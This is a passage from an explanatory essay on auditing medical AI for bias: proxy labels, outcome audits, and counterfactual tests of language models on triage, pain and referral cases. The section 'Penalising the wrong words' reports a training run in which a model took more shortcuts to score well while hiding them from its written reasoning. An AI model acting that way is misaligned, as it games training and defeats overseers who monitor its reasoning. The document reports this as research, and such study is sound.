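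The researchers also asked the models to give a one- or two-sentence reason for each recommendation. In the 21,143 reasons they analysed, the models mentioned ratings 57% to 91% of the time and price 42% to 56% of the time. They mentioned gender and ethnicity at most 0.03% of the time. Gillani and Baig conclude that a law requiring models to state their reasons would not have revealed the effects of names or list position.

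That conclusion is sound, although the omission is less damning than it looks. Nobody would expect a two-sentence reason to include every influence of 2 or 3 percentage points, and an honest summary of the main factors would also leave out the doctor's name. But a small influence, applied to thousands of patients, can shift a lot of work from one group of doctors to another, and no individual explanation is likely to mention it.

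It is also unclear how far the results apply to the models patients use. All seven models in the main study were small. Six were open models that the researchers ran on their own equipment, and the seventh was OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. The preference for women ranged from almost zero to clearly positive across these models. Different names from the same group had different effects, so some of the apparent response to ethnicity may be a response to particular names. Gillani and Baig also tested four larger Claude models on 50 choices each. These too chose women somewhat more often, but their strongest preference was for East Asian names, which had made no difference in the main study. Fifty choices are too few to establish either pattern.

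### Penalising the wrong words

A developer might try to fix a biased model by penalising it during training whenever its reasoning mentions a factor it shouldn't use. But the model can avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning the factor while still using it.

Something like this happened at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of getting a high mark in training without properly doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the accompanying safety report. During training, shortcut-related words became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the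 signs are a fair count of the shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. It was a small run that was separate from any released model and did not involve medicine. But a company that penalised a medical model for writing about race could end up with a model that used race just as much and mentioned it less, which would make the bias harder to find.

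### Explanations as clues

Explanations are more useful to people who can test them. Developers have used them to find faults that did not show up in accuracy figures. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* describes work by DeGrave and colleagues on networks that seemed able to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks were relying on the borders of the images and on markers and annotations added by radiographers, so they were likely to fail at a hospital that labelled its X-rays differently. A developer who sees a heat map highlight a marker can cover the marker and run the network again, which the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment could not do.

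Patients can benefit from explanations that make a specific, checkable claim. If the clinic tells the woman that a fifth medicine would have raised her score to 8, it can prove this by changing the record and running the software again. These counterfactual explanations also seem easier to understand. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates one experiment as the most rigorous of those it reviewed. In that experiment, 118 people without medical expertise saw either a counterfactual explanation, a LIME explanation or a type of heat map. Those who saw counterfactual explanations reported better understanding, more satisfaction and more trust than the others, though more trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable.

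A model's written reasoning can also contain its own bias. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that a model may give two patients the same diagnosis but assume that one of them won't take her medicine or exaggerates her pain. If a doctor copies this into the patient's notes, it may affect her treatment for years. A hospital can search a model's explanations for such remarks. Finding them would be good evidence of a problem, but finding none would be weak evidence of fairness, for the same reason that the nurses' denials were weak evidence in the pain study.

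### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin proposes building models that people can read instead of explaining black boxes. A perfectly faithful explanation would reproduce everything the black box does, so the hospital could use the explanation instead. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matches the model for 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and neither those patients nor their doctors can tell that it is wrong for them.

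A readable model can be a short points formula, a list of if-then rules, or a sum in which each input contributes according to its own curve, which shows a doctor how the risk changes with age or blood pressure. Its explanation is faithful because it is the calculation itself. With such a model, the woman with one admission could read the rule that medicines count only after an admission, and so could someone at the vendor before the software reached a clinic.

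Images are harder, because no doctor can interpret a rule about single pixels. Rudin's group has built networks that compare parts of a new image with examples from the training data and base the answer on how closely they match. A radiologist can look at the matching examples, but may not be able to tell whether the network matched two patches of lung for texture, brightness or something no human would notice.

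The main objection to readable models is that they may be less accurate. Rudin doubts this for data such as medical records, and adds that developers who can see what a model is doing will find mistakes in the data and end up with a better model. Epic's second sepsis model is harder to follow than the first and more accurate, but hospitals could also train the second version on their own patients. The two versions' results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the more complex design.

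A fair test would be to train a black box and a simpler, readable model on the same records to predict the same outcome, then compare their errors for each group of patients. A hospital could repeat the test for each new use, because the difference in errors may be negligible for a referral score and large for an X-ray. If the simpler model missed 20 more heart conditions in every 1,000 patients, the hospital would have to decide whether being able to read the model was worth that many missed diagnoses. If there were no difference, buying the black box would be hard to justify.

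## Testing a model against patient records

An outcome audit, which compares a model's scores with what later happened to patients, can reveal bias even if nobody can follow the calculation. This is one reason defenders of black-box models say bias is easier to find and fix in software than in people.

### Why software may be easier to test

Mullainathan bases this claim on two of his own studies. In the résumé experiment, employers called back applicants with distinctively white names 50% more often than applicants with equivalent résumés and distinctively Black names. This was strong evidence of discrimination across the job market, but it could not show that any one firm was at fault. Fixing the problem would have required changing the minds of many hiring managers, and Mullainathan notes that training against unconscious bias seems to have a modest effect at best. In the study of care-management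 software, he and his colleagues traced the bias to a single design decision and built a corrected version. He compares the software to a camera that doesn't register dark skin, which is much easier to fix than a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) argue more generally in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* that building an algorithm forces people to be far more specific about their decisions than they usually are, and that an investigator can check those specifics. Mullainathan (2019), in *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, a talk to lawyers and economists, gives the example of a hiring manager who may not know what she is looking for in an applicant, or may lie about it, whereas a developer has to write into the code exactly what the software should predict.

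Kleinberg and colleagues say that law and regulation have to change before algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. Mullainathan wants stored data and trained auditors, and points out that financial firms already keep and report detailed records without giving up their commercial secrets. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. In the model, there is less discrimination when private developers have to disclose their algorithms than when people make all the decisions, even if some of the developers are prejudiced. The result is theoretical, and a real regulator might not have the staff to study what companies disclose.

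Without such rules, software that is easy to test may go untested for years. Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it* says that the care-management software was in use on a massive scale before anyone, including its makers, buyers and regulators, noticed its bias.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) tested that software in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. US hospitals and insurers use it to choose patients for programmes that offer people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The paper does not name the product, but PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identifies it as Impact Pro and says it affects an estimated 100 million Americans.

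Vendors keep secret much of what an auditor needs, but these researchers had the software's scores, the data behind them, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later medical records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year the software used the previous year's insurance claims to score every patient. The claims covered age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, and the software did not use race. It automatically identified the top 3% of patients by score for the programme and referred the rest of the top 45% to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

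The researchers tested whether the scores were calibrated. A model is calibrated across groups if patients with the same score turn out, on average, to have the same outcome, whatever their group. If R is the score and Y is the outcome, this means that

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black],

where E is an average and the terms after the bar say which patients it covers. The result depends on what Y is.

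| Outcome (Y) | Patients compared | Black patients | White patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of care | Median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost of care | Top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Number of chronic conditions | Score at the cut-off for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The software roughly passes for cost but fails badly for health. At the cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. Because this count includes only conditions that doctors had diagnosed, the researchers also looked at measurements such as blood pressure and blood tests. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, and worse kidney function and anaemia.

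The software passed one test and failed the other because its developers had trained it to predict cost. The quantity a model learns to predict is called its label. Cost was a proxy label, which is a measurable substitute for the quantity of interest, in this case the patient's need for care.

For example, suppose that each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a White patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A White man with four conditions and a Black man with five would each cost $8,000 a year. Even software that predicted costs perfectly would give them the same score, although the Black man is sicker.

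Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poor patients' difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to White doctors.

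An audit that looked only at who was selected could easily have missed the bias. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the records in the sample but 17.7% of those above the cut-off, and their average score was slightly higher than White patients', so the software might have appeared to favour them. But Black patients had an average of 1.9 chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for White patients, so a fair score would have selected even more of them.

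To estimate how many more Black patients would be selected, the researchers ran a simulation. They took a White patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients on either side were equally ill, and the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase is a good measure of how unfair the selection was, but better software would probably not reach 46.5%, because the swaps relied on illnesses recorded during the year being predicted, and no model would have those records in advance.

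### Training a model on a different label

An experiment by Obermeyer and colleagues gives a more realistic estimate. They trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models did not use race and differed only in their labels. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

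| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. It also made the model worse at finding the most expensive patients, but a hospital running the programme to save money would have lost little of its potential savings. These programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and the chronic-conditions model was almost as good as the total-cost model at finding patients with avoidable costs (18.2% compared with 18.7%).

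A readable model would not have prevented this bias. The developers could have predicted cost with a short points formula, and a doctor could have approved every line, since more illnesses and hospital admissions do lead to higher costs. She would have found the problem only by asking what the formula was meant to predict.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the test on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers suggested keeping the inputs and the training method but replacing the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

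Mullainathan considers two explanations for why the developers chose cost. Hospitals and insurers care about money, so they may have got the software they wanted. Or the developers may have used cost because it was convenient, without realising what would follow. He thinks the company's willingness to help supports the second explanation. Obermeyer told Scientific American (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*) that cost summarises people's health needs efficiently, appears in many data sets and requires no cleaning. The industry's own tests would not have exposed the problem. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

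The 84% reduction comes from running a prototype on stored records. It suggests that this sort of bias is easy to correct, but it does not measure how many patients got extra nursing. New software also does not remove the original inequality, in which Black patients receive less care than equally ill White patients. Mullainathan makes a similar point about Amazon, which reportedly scrapped a résumé-screening program because it was sexist. The program had learned from the company's past hiring decisions, and scrapping it did not change how the company hired people.

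### Doctors who could overrule the score

For most patients, the software's score was not final. Their doctors could also see information from medical records and insurance claims, so they had a chance to correct the score's bias. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with those other methods would have chosen for the same number of places.

| How patients were chosen | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
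| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted illness, ignoring the original score | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but even that may overstate the correction. By the paper's own statistical test, the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance. The enrolled patients were also no sicker, as a group, than patients drawn at random from those with similar scores. A model that selected patients by illness would have found patients with about twice as many active conditions while taking the same number from each score band.

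Doctors may have had good reasons for some of their choices, such as knowing that a patient would not use the extra help. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as those about nursing homes and gaps in insurance. Because the doctors were working from the software's list, the comparison cannot show whom they would have chosen without it. It is better evidence against relying on doctors to catch a biased score than for the claim that doctors are more biased than software.

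Direct comparisons between algorithms and people are harder to find. In a *Nature* news report copied in the AI Incident Database (2019), the computer scientist Rayid Ghani describes comparing algorithms with human decisions in public health, criminal justice and education. His team found that the algorithms were biased, but less so than the people. The analyses were unpublished, so outsiders could not check how the team had measured bias.

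Mullainathan's talk gives more detail about a comparison with New York judges, who decide which defendants wait for trial in jail. He and his colleagues trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would commit crimes if released. In simulations, it could have cut the number of people in jail by about 40% without increasing crime. At the judges' own release rate, it detained slightly more minority defendants than they did. The researchers then required it to release the same proportion of every racial group, and the benefits stayed about the same. Nobody could expect judges to follow such an instruction so exactly. But the algorithm predicted an outcome that closely matched what the law told judges to consider, whereas few medical decisions depend on a single outcome.

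### Other biased labels

The study drew attention from regulators as well as researchers. The civil liberties group NYCLU reported that New York's Department of Financial Services was investigating Impact Pro. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that use such software, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) say they have since found the same problem in other settings. In their work with dozens of insurers, healthcare providers, technology companies and regulators, the most common cause of bias was a badly chosen label.

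They contrast this with the pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. It measures the right quantity but is less accurate for Black patients, probably because its makers calibrated it mostly on White patients. Comparing its readings with blood tests for each group reveals the problem. The same kind of check would have missed the problem with the care-management software, because the software predicted cost accurately for both groups. No automatic test can detect a badly chosen label, so someone first has to decide what the software should predict.

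The playbook's examples come from organisations that worked with its authors, so they can't show how common biased labels are across healthcare. One company, Milliman (2020), applied the 2019 study's definition of bias to two of its own models, which use the diagnoses of patients on Medicare (the US public insurance programme for older people), and found no sign of racial bias. The company has an interest in that result, but an outsider with similar data could repeat the test.

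Proxies other than cost also cause trouble. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) describes the Framingham Risk Score, which doctors used to decide who should take statins. The score predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. An expanded version included heart failure, but the calculator that US heart associations later introduced left it out. The American Heart Association added it again in a newer set of equations.

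Even a recorded diagnosis is a proxy for disease, because a doctor has to suspect the disease and test for it before it is recorded. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared models trained on recorded diagnoses of diabetes with models trained on a blood test. Each model picked 10% of the participants for testing, and the researchers counted how many people with undiagnosed diabetes each would have found.

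| Participants who were not white | Trained on recorded diagnoses | Trained on blood tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undiagnosed participants picked for testing | 26% | 74% |
| Undiagnosed diabetes found | 32% | 89% |

The proportion found among white participants did not change. The improvement is large, but it came from testing more people, not from choosing them more accurately. Only about 3% of the non-white participants each model selected had diabetes. Undiagnosed diabetes was nearly four times as common among non-white participants (2.6% against 0.7%), and the model trained on diagnoses had ranked too many of them below white participants who were at lower risk. Testing many more people is worthwhile when the test is a cheap blood test, but might not be when the test can injure them.

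Changing the label also helped groups that an audit by race would not have examined. The share of undiagnosed anaemia cases that the model found rose from 12% to 23% among men, and from 25% to 43% among participants under 55. Doctors may be less likely to consider anaemia in these patients, so a model trained on their diagnoses would be more likely to miss it too.

Researchers have also tried to make such audits quicker. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method for comparing possible labels on a small sample. The paper reports that, in a test on the cost problem, the method could identify the label that led to the least bias from the records of 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White, who made up 3% of the available data. A hospital could use such a method before training a model if its records contain a better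 label. *KAISEN* (2026) offers a repeatable procedure for auditing models on 16 disease-prediction tasks. It reports several measures of fairness, which can conflict, and leaves each hospital to decide which failures are unacceptable.

### Auditing doctors from their records

Hospitals record what doctors decide and what happens to their patients, so an auditor could look for bias in those records too. Jung and colleagues use a three-step method called risk-adjusted regression to compare how doctors treat people with equal risk.

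For referrals to a heart specialist, the auditor would begin by estimating each patient's risk, R, which is the chance that she has a heart condition. This estimate should use everything in the record, including details such as her postcode that may be linked to race. Next, the auditor would fit an equation that predicts referrals from R and the patient's group, leaving out everything else. Suppose that doctors refer 30% of men and 20% of women whose risk is 10%, and 60% of men and 50% of women whose risk is 30%. The equation would be

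chance of referral = 0.15 + 1.5 × R − 0.10 × woman,

where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. Women are 10 percentage points less likely to get a referral than men who need one equally.

Last, the auditor would calculate how wrong the risk estimates would have to be to explain the gap. In this equation, each extra percentage point of risk raises the chance of referral by 1.5 points. The 10-point gap would disappear if women's true risk were about 7 points lower than that of men with the same estimate (10 ÷ 1.5). Doctors defending the referrals would have to explain what they had seen in the men that could account for such a large difference.

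Jung and colleagues demonstrated the method on records of 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers could frisk people they suspected of carrying a weapon, and recorded their reasons on a standard form. They frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. Only 1.7% of frisks turned up a weapon.

Comparing people who matched on everything in the record reduced the gap to 3 or 4 points, but this comparison introduced included-variable bias because some of the recorded reasons, such as "furtive movements", were poor predictors of weapons and were more common for Black and Hispanic people. When Jung and colleagues adjusted only for the estimated risk of carrying a weapon, the gap was about 15 points. This was larger than the original gap because the white people officers stopped were, on average, more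 likely to be armed.

The officers must also have noticed things they did not write down. To see how much this could matter, the researchers deleted 20 items from the forms, including whether the person fitted a suspect's description, and estimated the risks again. The estimates changed by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Even if the original estimates were wrong by that much, the gap would still be at least 7.5 points.

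The same problem would probably be worse in medicine. A doctor may see two patients with almost identical records, one grey and gasping and the other chatting comfortably. If the doctor refers only the first, an auditor working from the records may find nothing to explain the difference. The clinic's referral software never receives these observations, so they cannot be the reason for a low score. If the clinic stores the software's inputs, an auditor can examine everything that could have affected the result, but an auditor of doctors has to guess how much the unrecorded details mattered. Those details may also be why a good doctor makes better decisions than the software.

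Software also scores every patient, including those it does not select. Doctors usually record only whether they referred a patient, so an auditor can't tell whether they thought a patient they didn't refer was just below the threshold or far below it. In the care-management study, the researchers could also track later illnesses in patients who had not been selected. The police data, however, contained no record of weapons on people whom officers did not frisk, so Jung and colleagues had to estimate those people's risk from the people officers did frisk. Similarly, when software decides who gets a heart scan, there are no scan results for the patients it does not select, so their risk has to be estimated from the patients who were scanned.

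Risk-adjusted regression also needs a clear outcome to predict. A frisk shows whether someone is carrying a weapon, and a specialist can usually establish whether a patient has heart disease. But no later test can show how much pain a patient was in, so hospital records would be a poor way to check for the bias that researchers found when they showed fictional patients to nurses and trainees.

It is hard to get a reliable result for one doctor, as it is in experiments with invented patients. If a doctor refers 30% of men and 20% of women with the same risk, an auditor would need about 290 patients of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A family doctor could take years to see that many patients with possible heart disease.

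A single average can also hide differences that go in opposite directions. In New York, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, but did the reverse when the risk was high. Doctors might refer women less often than men when symptoms are mild and more often when they are severe. These differences could cancel out in the average, so an auditor should look at the gap at each level of risk, whether the decisions come from doctors or software.

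The argument that developers have to state their software's aim is weaker for language models. The developers of the care-management software had to specify that it should predict cost, and the researchers could see that this was the wrong target. The developers of a language model train it mainly on large amounts of text, without specifying which patients need a referral. Jung and colleagues warn that such a model's recommendations are not guaranteed to match a sound estimate of the outcome that matters, and that it could reproduce the disparities of the people it imitates. An auditor of a language model has no medical label to inspect, but she can still test the model on as many patient records as she likes.

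## Testing a model by changing only the patient's identity

An auditor can use patient records to show that a model gives women lower scores than equally ill men, but she has to adjust for differences in age, medical history and much else. With a language model, she can run a counterfactual audit, in which she writes the case herself. She describes one breathless, anaemic patient twice, once as a woman and once as a man, and each time asks the model whether to refer the patient to a heart specialist. If the model keeps referring the man and not the woman, the words that signal the patient's sex must be the cause, because the two versions are otherwise identical.

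### How the audit works

The auditor starts with a case that contains everything the decision requires, then creates versions that differ only in the patient's identity. She might describe the patient as "a 58-year-old Black woman", use a name that suggests a sex and an ethnic group, or add a line about income or housing. She can also combine traits, because a bias against Black women may not show up in the averages for women or for Black patients. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) combines sex and race in this way in emergency cases.

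She sends each version as a separate request so that the other version cannot influence the answer. She does this for many cases, preferably several times each, because any single answer might be a fluke. Then she pairs the answers to the two versions of each case and records how often they differ (the flip rate) and which patient got the better answer when they differed.

Finally, she has to allow for false positives. An audit with four races and two sexes compares seven identities with a white man. With ten models and three decisions, that makes 210 comparisons, so she has to require stronger evidence for each one.

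A doctor would probably recognise a case repeated with only the patient's identity changed, but a model can't. Model answers are also cheap to collect. Young and Matthews (2026) analysed 58,080 answers in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They ran some of the models on their own computer, and the companies that hosted the others charged $14.68 in total.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

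Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an auditor can send the same case twice and get different answers. The noise floor is how often this happens. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured it by running 16 invented cases ten times each through a model identified as Claude Haiku 4.5. The model made several decisions about each patient, and across all pairs of runs of the same case, its decisions differed 8.7% of the time. In a pilot, it had recommended intensive care for a patient with signs of heart damage, then decided against it when given the same text again.

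The noise floor depended heavily on the decision. It was 2.2% for whether a patient needed intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious with controlled drugs, a question for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall noise floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither the model's size nor its developer predicted it. An auditor therefore has to measure the noise floor of the model she is testing.

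Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer all ten times for 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. The disagreement came from the other 21, which were borderline decisions where a patient's identity could most easily change the answer.

Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, a model always picks the most probable next word, and three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer stopped contradicting themselves. A model hosted by an outside company still contradicted itself in about 2% of comparisons. This can happen because a busy server does its arithmetic in a slightly different order each time. Running each case five times and using the most common answer cut Claude Haiku 4.5's noise floor by 39%, but the result describes what patients would get only if the hospital uses the same method.

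### 120 changed answers out of 1,000

Suppose the clinic replaces its scoring software with a language model. An auditor writes 1,000 cases of possible heart disease and describes each patient once as a woman and once as a man. She runs both versions through the model, then runs the woman's version again.

| Answers compared | Pairs that differed (of 1,000) |
| --- | --- |
| Woman's version and the same version again | 90 |
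| Woman's version and man's version | 120 (the model referred only the woman in 60 and only the man in 60) |

The model's advice changed for 12% of patients when their sex was changed. But rerunning the model with no changes to the cases produced 90 changes in advice, so changing the patient's sex added only about 30.

Those 30 are weak evidence of bias. Random variation alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 0.3% of the time. But the model may have reacted to the new wording rather than to the patient's sex, since almost any change in wording can alter a borderline answer. A careful auditor would also add an irrelevant detail to each case and count how many answers change.

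The changes also favour neither sex. The model referred exactly as many women as men, and after allowing for chance, the true difference in referral rates is probably no more than about 2 percentage points. If the model had instead referred only the man in 90 of the 120 pairs and only the woman in 30, the flip rate would still have been 12%, but men would have had a 6-point advantage. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in a million audits.

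A flip rate can also hide a real bias. Let m be the chance that the model refers a particular patient described as a man, and w the chance if the same patient is described as a woman. Two separate answers to the man's version will differ with probability 2m(1 − m), which is the noise floor for that version. For the woman's version it is 2w(1 − w). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (m − w)².

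Because the formula squares the difference, even a substantial bias adds little to the flip rate. If m is 60% and w is 50%, the noise floors are 48% and 50%, and the expected flip rate is 49% + 1% = 50%. In 1,000 such cases, the auditor would see about 500 changes instead of 490, and could easily conclude that the model was fair. But the model would have referred only the man in about 300 of those pairs and only the woman in about 200, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

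But an even split doesn't prove that a model is fair, because opposite biases can cancel out here too. If the model favoured men by 17 points in half the cases (those with chest pain, say) and women by 17 points in the rest, it would produce about 30 extra changes but no overall difference. To check for this, the auditor would need to run each version many times and compare different kinds of case. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an audit of Chinese language models, used 32 versions of each of 19 cases and ran every version 25 times.

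### Large differences in emergency care

The best-known medical audit of this kind found large differences. In April 2025, Omar, Soffer and colleagues published a test of nine language models in *Nature Medicine*. They gave the models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that they compared these recommendations with doctors' answers and with what each model recommended when the case gave no patient background.

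The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and more often advised no further tests for those described as low-income. They were also more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The paper adds that these patterns held across all nine models and after correction for multiple comparisons.

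Random variation can't explain a sixfold difference. Omar and colleagues also reran 100 of the cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions. Bellibatlu and colleagues object that a model's overall rates can be stable while its answers for individual patients keep changing. For example, it might order scans for 30 of 100 patients every time, but not always the same 30. This is a good reason to distrust a raw flip rate. It matters much less for Omar's main results, which compare how often whole groups received each recommendation, because random changes in both directions mostly cancel out over 1,000 cases.

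It is harder to say who was worse off. If rich patients got more scans, either poor patients missed scans they needed or rich patients got unnecessary ones. More mental health assessments could mean better care, or that a patient with a broken wrist has to answer questions about her mood because her notes say she is a lesbian.

### No clear difference in pain treatment

Young and Matthews looked for the kind of bias that pain experiments had found in medical trainees and nurses. They used six acute pain cases they had drafted with an AI model and 50 cases a clinician had written for an existing test, Q-Pain. Each patient appeared as a man and a woman of each of four races, identified either by a stated race and sex or by a name. They tested 17 models, some with more than one setting, for a total of 24 configurations. They compared the treatment of each identity with that of a White man with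 the same condition.

Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 were statistically significant before correction for the whole study, and none were afterward. All the differences in pain ratings were small. On the Q-Pain cases, the researchers ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on a 10-point scale in 237 of 238 comparisons, which is much stronger evidence than failing to find a difference.

Six differences remained significant under a less strict correction applied separately within each configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with reasoning switched on, offered an opioid to about 94% of Black men and 84% of White men.

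The results for opioids are less certain. In the first part of the study, which used four models and only the six drafted cases, the researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. With the Q-Pain cases, they could rule out differences of more than 10 points in most but not all comparisons. So a model could still undertreat one group by an amount that would matter to patients.

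The results varied far more between configurations than between patients. The table shows some of the Q-Pain results when the case stated the patient's race and sex.

| Configuration | White men offered an opioid | White men given the high dose | Largest difference in opioid offers for any other identity (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B, compressed copy | 74% | 6% | 0 |
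| Gemma 3 12B, fuller copy | 76% | 31% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | 97% | 11% | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | 84% | 8% | +10.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 33% | +2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 50% | +1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% | 93% | −0.7 |

Llama 3.2 chose the high dose for the same White men in 93% of its responses, and the compressed copy of Gemma 3 chose it in 6%. The researchers ran that copy on their own computer, stored with less numerical precision, while an outside company ran another copy of the same model with different software. The two copies gave almost identical pain ratings, but the outside company's copy chose the high dose five times as often. A hospital that audits one copy of a model and installs another may therefore be relying on results that don't apply to the one it uses.

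Some of the models were very unlikely to fail this test. In the first part of the study, Llama 3.2's pain rating for a given case never changed with the patient's identity, so its perfect equality is weak evidence of how it would treat patients in less obvious pain. In all 50 Q-Pain cases, the clinician offered the opioid at the low dose, and most of the configurations offered one to nearly every White man. The cases may have been too clear-cut for a patient's identity to matter, and a model that withheld opioids from Black patients only when the need was doubtful could pass.

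### Sorting children by urgency

An audit from October 2026 found much less stable answers. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to sort children arriving at an emergency department into five levels of urgency. They used records of 352 real visits, then 245 cases in the style of a triage handbook. They ran each case first with no personal details, then with one added phrase, such as the child's race or insurance status. The prompt told the models to ignore such information.

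The researchers first checked how consistently each model answered when rerun. They excluded one model because it gave the same answer in all five runs for fewer than 4% of the children. Seven of the others never changed an answer between runs.

Yet adding a phrase about race or language changed many answers. On the handbook cases, the share of answers that stayed the same ranged from 25% for one version of Google's MedGemma to 97% for MedLLaMA2, both of which had extra medical training. The share also varied with the type of case. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 74% of answers stayed the same on the handbook cases but only 47% on the hospital records.

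MedGemma and GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answers on every rerun, so these changes can't be random noise. But they aren't all racial bias, because the comparison case didn't mention race, and adding "White" changed answers too. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the hospital records.

| Detail added to the case | Rated less urgent | Rated more urgent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
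| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Arrived by ambulance, which called ahead | 5.4% | 27.6% |
| Concerns about safety at home | 1.7% | 33.0% |

The fairest test of racial bias is to compare the first two rows. Adding "White" led the model to rate 31 children as less urgent and 25 as more urgent, while adding "Black" led it to rate 37 as less urgent and 30 as more urgent. The net effect was nearly the same, so the model reacted to a mention of race without clearly favouring either group. The two housing phrases changed almost the same share of answers, 18.8% and 18.2%, but mostly in opposite directions. Nearly all the changed ratings for children with stable housing became less urgent, while most of those for homeless children became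 more urgent. An auditor who reported only the share of changed answers would have missed this difference, the clearest in the table.

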